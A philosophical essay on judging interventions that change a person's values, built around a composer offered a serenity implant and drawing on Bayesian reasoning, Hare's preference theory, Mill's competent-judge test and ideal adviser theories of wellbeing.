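# Judging welfare interventions by people's present values or by their values afterward

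## How an intervention can secure its own approval

Philosophers use the word wellbeing for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is good for others or morally admirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains it as how well a life is going for the person who lives it. When doctors, parents and friends try to improve someone's wellbeing, they usually check whether they succeeded by asking her afterward. This works well enough when she judges the result by roughly the values she had before. But some interventions change those values too. A drug, a religious conversion or brain surgery may leave her content with a life she would once have refused, and part of her contentment then comes from the intervention she is judging.

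When an intervention changes a person's values, she can judge it in two ways. Her earlier verdict uses the values she held before the intervention, and her later verdict uses the values she holds after it. An intervention is self-endorsing if it changes her values so that she will approve of it whether or not it was good. The question is then whether to count the earlier verdict, the later one, some combination of them, or neither. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, treats later contentment as part of the outcome being judged, so it can't serve as an independent check on that outcome.

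### The composer and the implant

Suppose a composer suffers long, recurring spells of sadness, and surgeons offer her an implant that would make her serene for the rest of her life but end her wish to compose. Her memory, intelligence and friendships would survive. She understands all of this and refuses, because writing music matters more to her than being free of sadness. Had she accepted, she would have been glad. She would remember her years of composing without wanting to return to them, and would think that, when she was sad, she had nearly made the mistake of refusing.

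If the composer declines, she will presumably stay glad that she declined, so she would approve of either choice afterward. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses the reverse case, in which a person will prefer being unmarried if he marries and being married if he does not, so he will regret either choice. In both cases the person's later judgment depends on the choice already made, which makes it a poor guide to choosing.

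An intervention can meet with four combinations of verdicts.

| | Glad afterward | Sorry afterward |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts beforehand** | Both verdicts favour it | She wanted it and comes to regret it |
| **Refuses beforehand** | She opposed it and comes to welcome it (the composer) | Both verdicts oppose it |

When a person's present and later values give the same verdict on an intervention, anyone who wants to go by her own values knows what to do. Agreement doesn't prove the verdict right, since she may have been misinformed throughout, and a later approval that the implant was bound to produce adds little to an earlier one. The hard cases are the two in which the verdicts differ. The composer is one. In the other, a contented composer takes a drug to deepen her music, but it leaves her longing for a quiet life and sorry that she took it.

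People who argue about such cases often confuse three questions: what would be better for the composer, what her approval would be evidence of if she came to give it, and who may decide whether she gets the implant. Someone may think that the serene life would be better for her and still think that no surgeon may operate without her consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so a person could combine a highly elitist view of the good life with a strict ban on interfering in anyone's choices. (On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to this.) The evidential question is also separate. The implant may be good for the composer even if her gladness is almost no evidence that it is, just as a witness paid to say yes may still be telling the truth.

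### New information and new values

Not every change of mind raises the problem. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preference changes that come from new beliefs from those that come from a change in basic evaluations. If a woman buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and stops buying it when she no longer believes this, her beliefs have changed but she cares about her teeth as much as before.

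The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave a simple model of such changes in 1977. A person assigns a fixed value, u, to every complete way the world might be. Her utility for a proposition X, written U(X), is the average of u over the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how probable she thinks each of them is. When she comes to accept a new proposition A, her utility for X becomes

U_A(X) = U(A and X).

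Her ranking of the options may turn upside down, while u stays exactly as it was.

Suppose the composer had refused only because she feared that the implant would damage her hearing, and a trial then showed that it does not. She would change her mind in the way Jeffrey describes, and would have good reason to prefer the better-informed verdict. In the original case, however, the implant changes u itself. A rough test for telling the two cases apart is to give the person beforehand everything her later self will know, and see whether she still disagrees with that later self. In the original case she does, by stipulation. In practice the test is often impossible to run, especially for a transformative experience, which teaches what could not be known without it and also changes the person's core preferences.

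The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. If that held for every apparent change of values, the problem would hardly arise, because the composer and the serene woman would each still want the same things, only under different circumstances. The entry on preferences doubts this, since the formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints. The explanation is also a poor fit for the composer, who loses a wish without learning anything.

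### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing a signal of success, such as pleasure, reward or approval, directly, without achieving what the signal was meant to track. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which wireheads stimulate their own brains electrically, sometimes at the expense of everything else. Olds and Milner had reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate regions of their own brains, and in later experiments rats neglected food for the stimulation during restricted daily sessions. Accounts of this research usually leave out a 1981 finding, noted by Fekete, that rats with continuous access to both food and stimulation did not deprive themselves of food.

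Whether the composer's implant counts as wireheading depends on what one takes her moods to track. If serenity is supposed to indicate that a life is going well, the implant makes her serene without making her life go well. If her sadness is a malfunction that indicates nothing, the implant looks more like a repair. Wireheading and self-endorsement coincide when the signal being artificially produced is approval, but each can occur without the other. A man may hate the wire in his head and keep pressing the button, and an intervention may win someone's approval by changing her values without giving her any pleasure.

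### What theories of wellbeing make of the two verdicts

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so for them neither of the composer's verdicts makes the implant good or bad. Her earlier verdict is at best a forecast of how her life would feel, and her later one is a report of how it feels. Jeremy Bentham, who measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, would probably have advised the operation, unless composing gave her a great deal of joy between the bad spells. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they did nothing. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as though they had.

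Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, so changing her values also changes the standard for judging her life. If only her present desires count, the implant is bad for the composer. If we add up satisfied desires over her whole life, the implant may well be good for her, but by the same count, so may Derek Parfit's addictive drug. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) recounts Parfit's case, in which the drug gives its user an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning and the supply never runs out. Parfit thought that few people would accept the first injection, and he preferred theories that count only desires about one's life as a whole. But the composer has such a desire, and the serene woman she would become would have a different one.

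Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people apart from pleasure and desire. If making music belongs on the list, the composer loses something when she stops, even if she never misses it, and the serene woman's verdict is mistaken on that point. The composer could also be mistaken if she undervalues peace of mind. Some philosophers add that a listed good benefits a person only when she enjoys it or wants it. On that hybrid view, composing would not benefit the serene woman, because the implant has removed the wish that made it good for her.

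### What guaranteed approval is evidence of

Take an observer who has no idea whether the implant would be good for the composer and gives it a probability of 0.5. Let G stand for "the implant is good for her" and A for "she is glad afterward". Bayes' theorem, in the second form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives, yields the probability that the observer should hold after learning that she is glad:

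P(G given A) = P(G) × P(A given G) / [P(G) × P(A given G) + P(not G) × P(A given not G)].

The implant would almost certainly make her glad, whether or not it was good for her. Suppose the chance of gladness is 0.99 if the implant is good for her and 0.97 if it is bad. If she is glad, the probability that it was good for her is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.485), or about 0.505. The observer started at 0.5, so he has learned almost nothing. An operation on a painful knee, by contrast, leaves the patient's values alone. Suppose the chance of gladness is 0.9 if the operation was good for him and 0.2 if it was bad. The same formula then gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

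These numbers are only illustrations. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances of gladness, known as the likelihood ratio, which is 4.5 for the knee and about 1.02 for the implant. A ratio so close to one barely changes anyone's opinion. A sceptic who gave the implant a probability of 0.2 of being good for the composer moves to 0.203, and an enthusiast at 0.8 moves to 0.803. It would take about 74 independent reports from glad implant recipients to provide as much evidence as one report from a glad knee patient, and only if the observer knew the figures 0.99 and 0.97 very precisely. If both were really 0.98, no number of reports would help. Regret would be more informative. If the composer were sorry afterward, the probability that the implant was good for her would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, but the observer should expect regret only one time in fifty.

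The calculation leaves the probability that the implant is good for the composer unchanged, so it gives no reason to think the implant bad. If she is so attached to her music that she would turn down nearly any implant of this sort, good or bad, then her refusal is also little evidence of whether this one is good for her. The calculation also assumes that the implant's being good for her is distinct from her being glad of it. A desire theorist who counts later desires will reject that assumption, since on that view the serene woman's satisfaction is part of what makes the implant good.

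### Preferences for now and preferences for then

The philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person holds them and what time they concern. The composer's wish to work on her quartet this morning is a now-for-now preference. Her wish to still be writing music in ten years is now-for-then. If she has the implant and becomes serene, her wish in ten years for a quiet afternoon that day will be then-for-then. Hare's theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981) takes into account only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences.

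Heathwood gives a case that makes the restriction attractive. A man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but as the day approaches he becomes strongly averse to it. It seems to be in his interest to stay on the ground, however long he had wanted to jump. But suppose that if he stays on the ground, he will regret it for years. Heathwood thinks it may then be in his interest to force himself to jump, but Hare also leaves out this regret because it is a then-for-now preference.

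Hare's restriction excludes the composer's refusal, which is largely now-for-then because it concerns the years ahead. It also excludes the serene woman's gladness about the operation, which is then-for-now because it looks back. The restriction counts only how well each future would satisfy the preferences she would have while living it. The serene woman wants little and gets it, whereas the composer wants both her music and relief from her sadness and gets only the music. Oddly, the restriction therefore probably favors the implant without counting anyone's approval of the operation.

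The composer needs a reason to go along with this. Hare required prudent people to have an overriding present preference for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, thinks this requirement can easily look ad hoc. Hare also held that anyone who fully knows what she would prefer in some situation must already have a matching preference about it. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, replies that a person can know he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist without now wanting to cause pain in that case. The composer may think of the serene woman's indifference to music in much the same way. Even if Hare's principle is sound, it gives the composer only a preference about how to live if she has the implant, and she can still prefer never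 to have it.

Satisfying a newly created preference also may not be a benefit. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes *preference-affecting* views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones. On these views, the implant would lose most of its advantage. Voorhoeve starts from people's interest in having the preferences they want to have, and argues that we misrepresent a person if we judge a change in those wants by how well the new ones would be satisfied.

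Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, attacks Hare's restriction more directly by arguing against a similar one that Bykvist defends. In Moreno's example, a young person gives her adventurous youth a value of 10 and her quiet old age a value of −5, while in old age she gives her youth −3 and her old age 7. Hare and Bykvist would count only the 10 and the 7. Moreno thinks this looks right only because many attitudes to other times are merely counterfactual. A young woman who loves grapes, and knows she will dislike them when she is old, does not care whether her older self has any. Her "preference" for grapes in old age means only that she would enjoy some now, so ignoring it does her no harm. But if she does care what her older self will do, Moreno sees no good reason to leave that out. The composer wants her music to go on, and she cares now that it would stop with the implant.

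## Mill's test of the competent judge

The composer and the serene woman she would become disagree about the implant, and it seems natural to side with whichever of them knows both lives. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill turned this thought into a general rule in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). To decide which of two pleasures is worth more, he relied on competent judges, people who have experienced both and can appreciate both. The serene woman has lived both before and after the operation, but Mill did not accept every verdict from people who had tried both, and much of his argument explains whose verdicts to set aside.

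### What the test was for

Mill's opponents called utilitarianism a doctrine "worthy only of swine" because it held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends. They thought a human life must have some nobler purpose. Earlier utilitarians had answered that mental pleasures last longer than bodily ones and are safer and cheaper. Mill thought this answer succeeded, but added that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings are better by their nature. He found it absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when people judge everything else by quality as well.

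Crisp (1997), in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, illustrates what quality adds by imagining an angel who offers a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and an oyster's life of any length. If the values of pleasures simply add up, a long enough oyster's life must outweigh Haydn's. Mill can deny this if some pleasures are so much better in kind that no amount of the others makes up for losing them.

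Mill's test has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or nearly all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, provided they don't prefer it out of moral obligation. The stronger form identifies pleasures so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. The judges must also prefer such a pleasure when they know it brings more discontent, and must refuse to give it up for any quantity of the other pleasure that they are able to enjoy.

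Mill scatters his conditions on a judge through the chapter. She must know both pleasures and be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying them. She also needs what Mill calls "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation", since people can be wrong about their own pleasures. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, takes this condition to mean that a man who thinks toothache the worst pain should think again if older and wiser people disagree. Crisp adds that a judge must have enjoyed both pleasures in the proper way. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer can't say what the pleasure of reading Hegel is worth.

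Mill's case for the higher pleasures then runs roughly as follows.

1. If nearly all competent judges prefer one pleasure to another for its own sake, it is the more desirable of the two.
2. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality.
3. Competent judges markedly prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. No intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool is better satisfied.
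4. People who choose otherwise either lack one of the qualifications or are acting against their own judgment.
5. So the pleasures of the higher faculties are superior in quality.

Mill calls the preference in step 3 an unquestionable fact but cites no evidence for it. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that Mill didn't need any, because his opponents already believed that poetry is better than push-pin, a children's game, and he only had to show that a utilitarian could agree with them. This is a fair defence of Mill against his Victorian critics, but it is less useful for settling a disagreement by consulting judges, because then it matters what the judges would actually say.

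Mill's argument also draws a conclusion about pleasures from a choice between ways of life. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, imagines a fairy godmother who offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He would refuse, but he would almost certainly also refuse every book ever written if it meant never having bodily pleasure again. Gibbs similarly doubts that many people would agree to become disembodied spirits with unlimited time to think. People's refusal to live as pigs may show only that they want some of each kind of pleasure.

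### Whether the judges discover value or create it

Mill introduces the test as his answer to what "makes" one pleasure more valuable than another. Taken literally, the word suggests that a pleasure is better because the judges prefer it. Saunders names Elijah Millgram as a philosopher who takes the suggestion seriously, but Saunders himself reads the judges as witnesses, whose preference is evidence of value the pleasure already has. Crisp supports the witness reading with Mill's comparison between quality and intensity. Mill says that only people who have felt two pains can tell which is sharper, and nobody thinks that their saying so makes it sharper. Gibbs points out that each judge has to form a preference before there can be a consensus. If the consensus created the value, a judge would be like a voter who had to find out who had won before deciding how to vote.

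Mill's explanation of the preference supports the same conclusion. He attributes it chiefly to a sense of dignity, which makes people unwilling to sink into what they feel to be a lower grade of existence. The nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green objected that people who prefer a life for its dignity must already think it valuable, apart from wanting or enjoying it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. The entry compares this to Socrates' argument in Plato's *Euthyphro* that the gods love what is pious because it is pious, and do not make it pious by loving it.

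If the judges are witnesses, they can make mistakes, and Mill allows that they may disagree, in which case he says the majority's verdict must be final. Hauskeller finds this baffling. Once Mill has removed everyone whose judgment is distorted, the remaining judges should all be equally able to give the right answer, and nothing guarantees that most of them will favour the pleasures Mill calls higher. Crisp answers that Mill only thinks it reasonable to go with the majority, since the majority is more likely to be right. If three judges each have a 0.7 chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right with a probability of about 0.78. But this gain depends on independence, and judges with the same schooling or the same implant may all make the same mistake.

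### People who knew both and chose the lower

Many people who have enjoyed poetry later ignore it. Mill separates them into two groups. Some occasionally give in to temptation, as people overindulge while knowing that health is the greater good. They choose the lower pleasure while still judging the higher one better, so they are no evidence against the test. Others begin with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and gradually become lazy and selfish. Mill thinks they had already lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to the lower, so they did not choose the lower in preference to the higher. The capacity for nobler feelings is in most people "a very tender plant, easily killed", and it dies in many of the young because their work and company give them no chance to use it.

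Hauskeller accuses Mill of contradicting himself by claiming first that people who choose the lower pleasures fully appreciate the higher ones and then that they can't enjoy them. The charge seems mistaken, because Mill is answering separate objections about different people. A man who skips a concert to get drunk may love music as much as ever, but someone who hasn't listened to any for thirty years may not.

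Hauskeller's charge of circularity is harder to answer. Mill finds out which pleasures are higher by asking competent judges. If someone who has experienced both prefers the lower, Mill says that person has lost the capacity for the higher and is no longer competent. According to Hauskeller, the only sign of competence Mill offers is a preference for the pleasures he has already decided are higher, which would mean that no judge's verdict could count against him.

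Mill can avoid circularity because he describes the loss of capacity for higher pleasures partly by its causes. He says people lose their intellectual tastes for lack of time and opportunity, and anyone can check whether a particular person lacked those things without asking what he prefers. One could also test whether a lapsed reader can still follow a difficult novel and be moved by it, and whether his pleasure returns after a few months of practice. If it does, and he still prefers television, Mill ought to accept him as a competent judge who disagrees. Mill doubts that anyone equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower", but evidence could prove him wrong. The rule becomes circular only when someone infers the lost capacity from the preference alone. Mill comes close to doing this, since he names no one whose capacity he had checked.

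Even with such checks, the boundary between a changed preference and lost competence would be unclear. People who enjoy something less usually prefer it less, and there is no obvious point at which weak enjoyment becomes incapacity. A retired violinist who still likes chamber music, but less than he used to, might be a competent judge who has changed his mind, or he might be slowly losing his competence.

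### Cultivated taste as a bias

The capacity condition should also apply to people who prefer the higher pleasures. The philosopher Alan Ryan, whom both Crisp and Gibbs quote, complained that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery, any more than a sensualist leafing through Hume can estimate those of philosophy. Crisp admits this is true of some people, but says many philosophers he knows clearly enjoy physical pleasures as well. He is less sure about Mill, who thought many people had broken down trying to combine the two.

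Learning to love poetry changes what a person values, and people who have learned to love it are usually glad they did. So a literary education might be a self-endorsing intervention, as the implant is. Gibbs asks whether Mill's appeal to the experience of cultivated judges shows more than that people who take up a way of life and stick with it don't want to give it up for another.

Mill's conditions suggest an answer, though he does not spell it out. An education in poetry normally adds a capacity without removing the old ones. A woman who has learned to enjoy Wordsworth can still enjoy her dinner, so she can now compare the two pleasures. The neglect that Mill describes removes a capacity, which leaves people less able to compare. People may be content after either change, but only the education makes them better judges. This answer creates a problem for Mill, because an austere education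 that destroyed a student's enjoyment of food and company would disqualify the student as a judge, just as thirty years of television would.

Critics also call the test elitist. Crisp replies that Mill's view might be true even if it is unpalatable, and that it does not justify forcing poetry on anyone. On Mill's theory, the higher activities are valuable only if people enjoy them, and coercion would probably destroy that enjoyment.

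### Whether quality is compatible with hedonism

Mill says that only pleasure is good in itself, and critics including F. H. Bradley and G. E. Moore argued that this creates a dilemma for his view of higher pleasures. If a higher pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, then Mill is still measuring quantity. If it is better for some other reason, such as being nobler, then pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life good.

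Several defenders accept that higher pleasures are more pleasant but deny that this reduces quality to quantity. Henry West suggested that some experiences feel better than others without being more intense, and Jonathan Riley suggested that higher pleasures are infinitely more pleasant. Hauskeller replies that Mill never says so, and that reading Mill is not more pleasant than an orgasm by any ordinary standard. Crisp treats quality as another feature of an experience that affects how enjoyable it is, alongside its intensity and duration. He argues that every theory of welfare has to leave something unexplained, and that Mill may take it as a basic fact that the nature of an experience matters in this way. But Crisp wonders why nobility can't be valuable by itself if it can make an enjoyment more valuable.

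Saunders explains the two dimensions by comparing pleasure to wine. Someone who always prefers more of the same wine may still choose 125 ml of one wine over 250 ml of another, because the better quality makes up for the smaller glass. On this view, a large enough difference in either quality or quantity can outweigh a difference in the other. Saunders points out that Mill himself speaks of measuring quality against quantity, which would be pointless if quality always won. He thinks that when Mill writes of refusing any quantity of a lower pleasure, Mill is saying what would follow if judges had such a preference, and leaving open how often they do.

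This more modest reading also fits ordinary choices better. Hauskeller notes that a lover of Mozart may still sometimes choose sex over the opera, depending on whether he has already paid for the tickets and how long it has been since he last did either. Gibbs responds by distinguishing what is preferable in kind from what is preferable on a given evening. Gold is worth more than silver in equal amounts, but a large quantity of silver can be worth more than a little gold. Davies, in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, takes Mill's claim to concern the capacity for mental pleasure rather than single pleasures, which is another way to save a strong version of it. A man can miss the opera tonight without giving up his ability to enjoy it, so his choice doesn't show what he would accept in exchange for that ability.

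According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill is most consistent if happiness consists in exercising one's higher capacities, which would mean that he was not a hedonist. A hedonist can count the end of the composer's music as a loss only because enjoyment is lost with it. If exercising the capacity is itself a large part of happiness, she loses part of her happiness beyond that enjoyment, and the serene woman's failure to miss it does not show otherwise.

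### The composer as a judge

The serene woman remembers composing, so she knows both lives. Whether she can appreciate both depends on what the implant does. It may take away her wish to compose but leave her able to enjoy composing once she starts. She could then spend a month on a quartet, find the work absorbing, and still prefer her quiet afternoons. She would qualify as a judge under Mill's test even though the implant produced her preference, because the test covers what a judge knows and can enjoy but not where her preferences came from.

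If the notes now bore her, she is in the position of Mill's indolent adults, except that she lost her taste for music in an afternoon in hospital instead of over thirty years. Her memory can't make up for the loss, because she can report only that she used to be happy at the piano. A man who goes deaf can still testify to what music was worth, because he remembers it as a pleasure, misses it, and still has the taste by which he judges it. The serene woman has lost that taste, and as Hauskeller says of people who can no longer enjoy reading Mill, what they have lost no longer seems to them to be a pleasure at all.

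Before the intervention, the composer falls short as a judge in a different way. She knows composing thoroughly but has never known lasting serenity. The calm weeks between her spells of sadness have given her some idea of it, but she wanted to write music during those weeks too, so she has never experienced calm without that wish. She may also be unable to appreciate calm. Mill names tranquillity and excitement as the two main ingredients of a satisfied life, and remarks that people whose need for excitement is a disease find tranquillity dull. If the composer is like that, she also fails the capacity condition, and her refusal has no more authority than the serene woman's approval.

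Suppose the surgeons wait for one of her worst spells to ask again, and she agrees. Mill would not count her agreement as a considered preference for serenity. He thought that people with developed faculties imagine they would accept a lower existence only when they are so unhappy that they would trade their life for almost any other.

Mill would probably have sympathised with her refusal, since he distinguished happiness from contentment and thought that beings with small capacities for enjoyment are the most easily satisfied. But the serene woman keeps her intelligence and her friends, and can still read novels and argue about politics, so she is unlike Mill's pig or fool. Gibbs observes that Mill's comparisons are between extremes and don't establish how competent judges would rank two fully human lives with different mixtures of pleasures. A judge who would never choose to become a fool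 might still give up one of his talents to end long spells of misery.

### When no one is competent

If the implant removes the capacity to enjoy composing, neither of the composer's verdicts comes from a competent judge. Asking other people would not help, because everyone who has had the implant has lost the same capacity, and everyone who has refused it has not experienced the serenity it brings.

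If the judges' preference creates the value, then without any judges neither life is higher than the other. A defender of this reading could appeal to what a suitable judge would prefer if there were one, but that replaces Mill's experienced people with something closer to an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of the person. The reading also has the odd consequence that a surgeon who operated on everyone able to judge could make it false that the composer had lost anything of higher quality. It is easier to believe that the judges' preference is evidence of which life is better, so that one life may be better even when nobody is qualified to judge.

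People would have to rely on weaker evidence. In reply to Ryan, Gibbs argues that someone can assess a way of life without having lived it if he knows its parts and how others have fared in it. Karl Marx could see that the lives of English factory workers were miserable without becoming one of them. Socrates could compare the periods when he was free to philosophise with those when bodily needs or social duties kept him from it. Crisp makes a similar point about Mill's pig. No human has lived as one, but humans eat, sleep, play and have sex, so they know more about a pig's life than a pig knows about theirs. The composer can likewise draw on her calm weeks and on friends who seem serene. The serene woman can reread her old diaries and spend time with composers, though she will find it harder to recover what composing feels like.

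People who are calm by temperament and also write music can be competent judges of both serenity and composing. Crisp notes that Mill's judges must compare kinds of pleasure, because nobody has yet had the particular pleasures that a future choice will bring. If nearly all calm composers ranked composing above serenity, that would be some evidence about the two kinds. But they have never had to give up one to get the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that it isn't clear that what is more pleasurable for a competent judge is more pleasurable for someone who isn't one. Gibbs takes from Mill's *On Liberty* a similar distinction between the way of life that is best in itself and the one that best suits a particular person. Even if the calm composers are right that composing is the better pleasure, a composer for whom it comes with long spells of sadness might still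 be better off without it.

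## Whether living both ways gives special authority

Mill's judge must know both pleasures from experience, but people often have to choose between two lives when they have lived only one. Later philosophers replaced Mill's experienced judges with an imagined version of the chooser who knows everything she would need to know. This ideal adviser would understand both the composer's working life and the serene woman's quiet afternoons, and could tell the composer which to prefer. Critics doubt that anyone could know so much and still speak for the composer. Their objections depend on what a person gains by living a life, which also matters when real people claim authority because they have lived both ways.

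### From the experienced judge to the informed one

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea from Mill through Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt to Peter Railton. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick considered the view that what is good for someone is what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The forecast must be emotional because a man can know every fact about his coming retirement and still not imagine how bored he will be. In another passage, quoted in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Sidgwick asks what a man would *now* desire if he foresaw all the consequences of his options. Sidgwick therefore relies on the judgment of a very well-informed person before the experience, whereas Mill relies on people who have already had it.

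In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they can affect a desire. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. Someone who dislikes all dogs because one bit him as a child might find the dislike fading as he thinks about how few dogs bite, and Brandt would then call it irrational.

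Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that deconditioning could conceivably extinguish desires that nobody would call irrational. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would *actually* diminish it. Piper rejects this distinction because both claims are hypothetical, but they still seem to differ. Some treatment could conceivably remove the composer's wish to write music, and the implant would do so, but it doesn't follow that thinking hard about the facts would weaken the wish. If it would not, the wish passes Brandt's test.

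Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), adds a step. It starts with an actual person, A, and imagines giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, flawless instrumental reasoning, and full knowledge of her own constitution, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. We then ask this idealized person, A+, what she would want A to want, or to seek, if she were in A's actual condition and circumstances. Something is good for A if it would satisfy an interest that A+ identifies in this way.

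The extra step matters because A+ and A need different things. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, although Lonnie finds them distasteful.

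In Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist, who would give a certain rate of radioactive decay a probability of one fifth because that is its objective probability. Her opinion doesn't make it so. Lonnie-Plus's recommendation is likewise evidence of what is good for Lonnie, and on the more plausible reading of Mill, his judges' preferences are evidence in the same way.

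Lonnie is an easy case because, by the standards he already has, he will presumably be pleased to feel better. Railton ties what is good for someone at a given time to facts that hold at that time. He sets aside how interests change over a life, which is the question the composer's case depends on.

### How one mind could know many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He claims that some lives can be properly evaluated only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. An adviser who must compare all the lives open to someone would therefore need first-hand knowledge of each, without letting any of them change how she experiences the rest.

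Suppose an adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Sobel's example is a person's possible first kisses. Once the adviser has had several, the next cannot be like the kiss of someone who has never kissed anyone. The composer's adviser would have the same trouble. If she lived forty years as a composer and then forty as the serene woman, she would remember a career that the serene woman never had. If she lived them in the reverse order, she would remember decades of calm during the composer's bad spells. Railton had suggested working out what A+ would want by adding to A's beliefs a little at a time, but only if the order of the additions made no difference in the end, which he admitted was "a big 'if'".

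Alternatively, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, so that every first kiss is really a first, and recover all the memories at the end. But she must still judge the lives from some particular point of view, and suddenly remembering a life from the outside may be very unlike living it. An adviser whose tastes resemble the composer's might remember the serene years as a long, dull wait. Sobel adds that the process could drive her mad. Even a sane adviser might see any ordinary life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person she advises would be better off dead. Her reaction would then reflect how much she would lose by living an ordinary life, and might be poor evidence of how good such a life is.

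*Against utilitarianism* summarises a reply by Stephen Campbell, in which the adviser compares lives two at a time and awards points, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. The ranking would be rough, but people rely on rough rankings every day. This is a good answer if the adviser only has to say which life felt better. But the composer's reason for refusing the implant was not that she expected to feel worse, so even a reliable ranking of feelings would not address it.

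The philosopher Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to live the lives being compared. He doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. He is right that such knowledge isn't itself a judgment of value, but people often can't judge well without it. Someone who has read everything about pineapple but never tasted it can still be wrong about whether she would like it.

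Even if one adviser could hold all these memories, we would still have to decide which self should receive them. A person's outlook changes with age, so idealising her at twenty and at sixty may produce two advisers who disagree. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. The composer's adviser may tell her to keep writing, while the serene woman's may recommend the implant. Both advisers know all the facts, so adding information has not resolved the original disagreement.

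*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* examines whether Sobel's objections damage a proposal for having an AI system work out what people value. It considers a parliament of advisers, each keeping the outlook of one possible life, who would vote and trade with one another. No adviser would need amnesia, and a method for estimating someone's good can tolerate errors that would undermine a definition of it. But no adviser would have lived all the lives being compared, and a parliament would not help the composer much if she and the serene woman had one seat each.

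### Whether the adviser speaks for the person advised

Connie Rosati raised a different difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and that becoming fully informed may change what they care about. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her fully informed adviser must be able to empathise with them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may be unmoved by what this adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would.

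Railton can reply that his adviser, the informed self, says what she would want in the actual self's place, and so can allow for tastes she doesn't share. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this doesn't explain how she is to make that allowance. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but this desire reflects the man's own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. An informed self could likewise want things for the actual self that serve only the informed self's goals. We could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but being benevolent means aiming at someone's wellbeing, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

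Railton saw part of this problem. He compares finding out someone's interests to a measurement that may disturb what it measures, since giving a person the necessary information may change the interests we wanted to discover. He thought this called for caution and a theory of the disturbance, not scepticism. The disturbance hardly matters for Lonnie, because learning about dehydration leaves his other concerns alone. But the composer's adviser has to learn what it is like to be untroubled by the loss of music, and this may well change her attitude to that loss, which is what the composer wants advice about.

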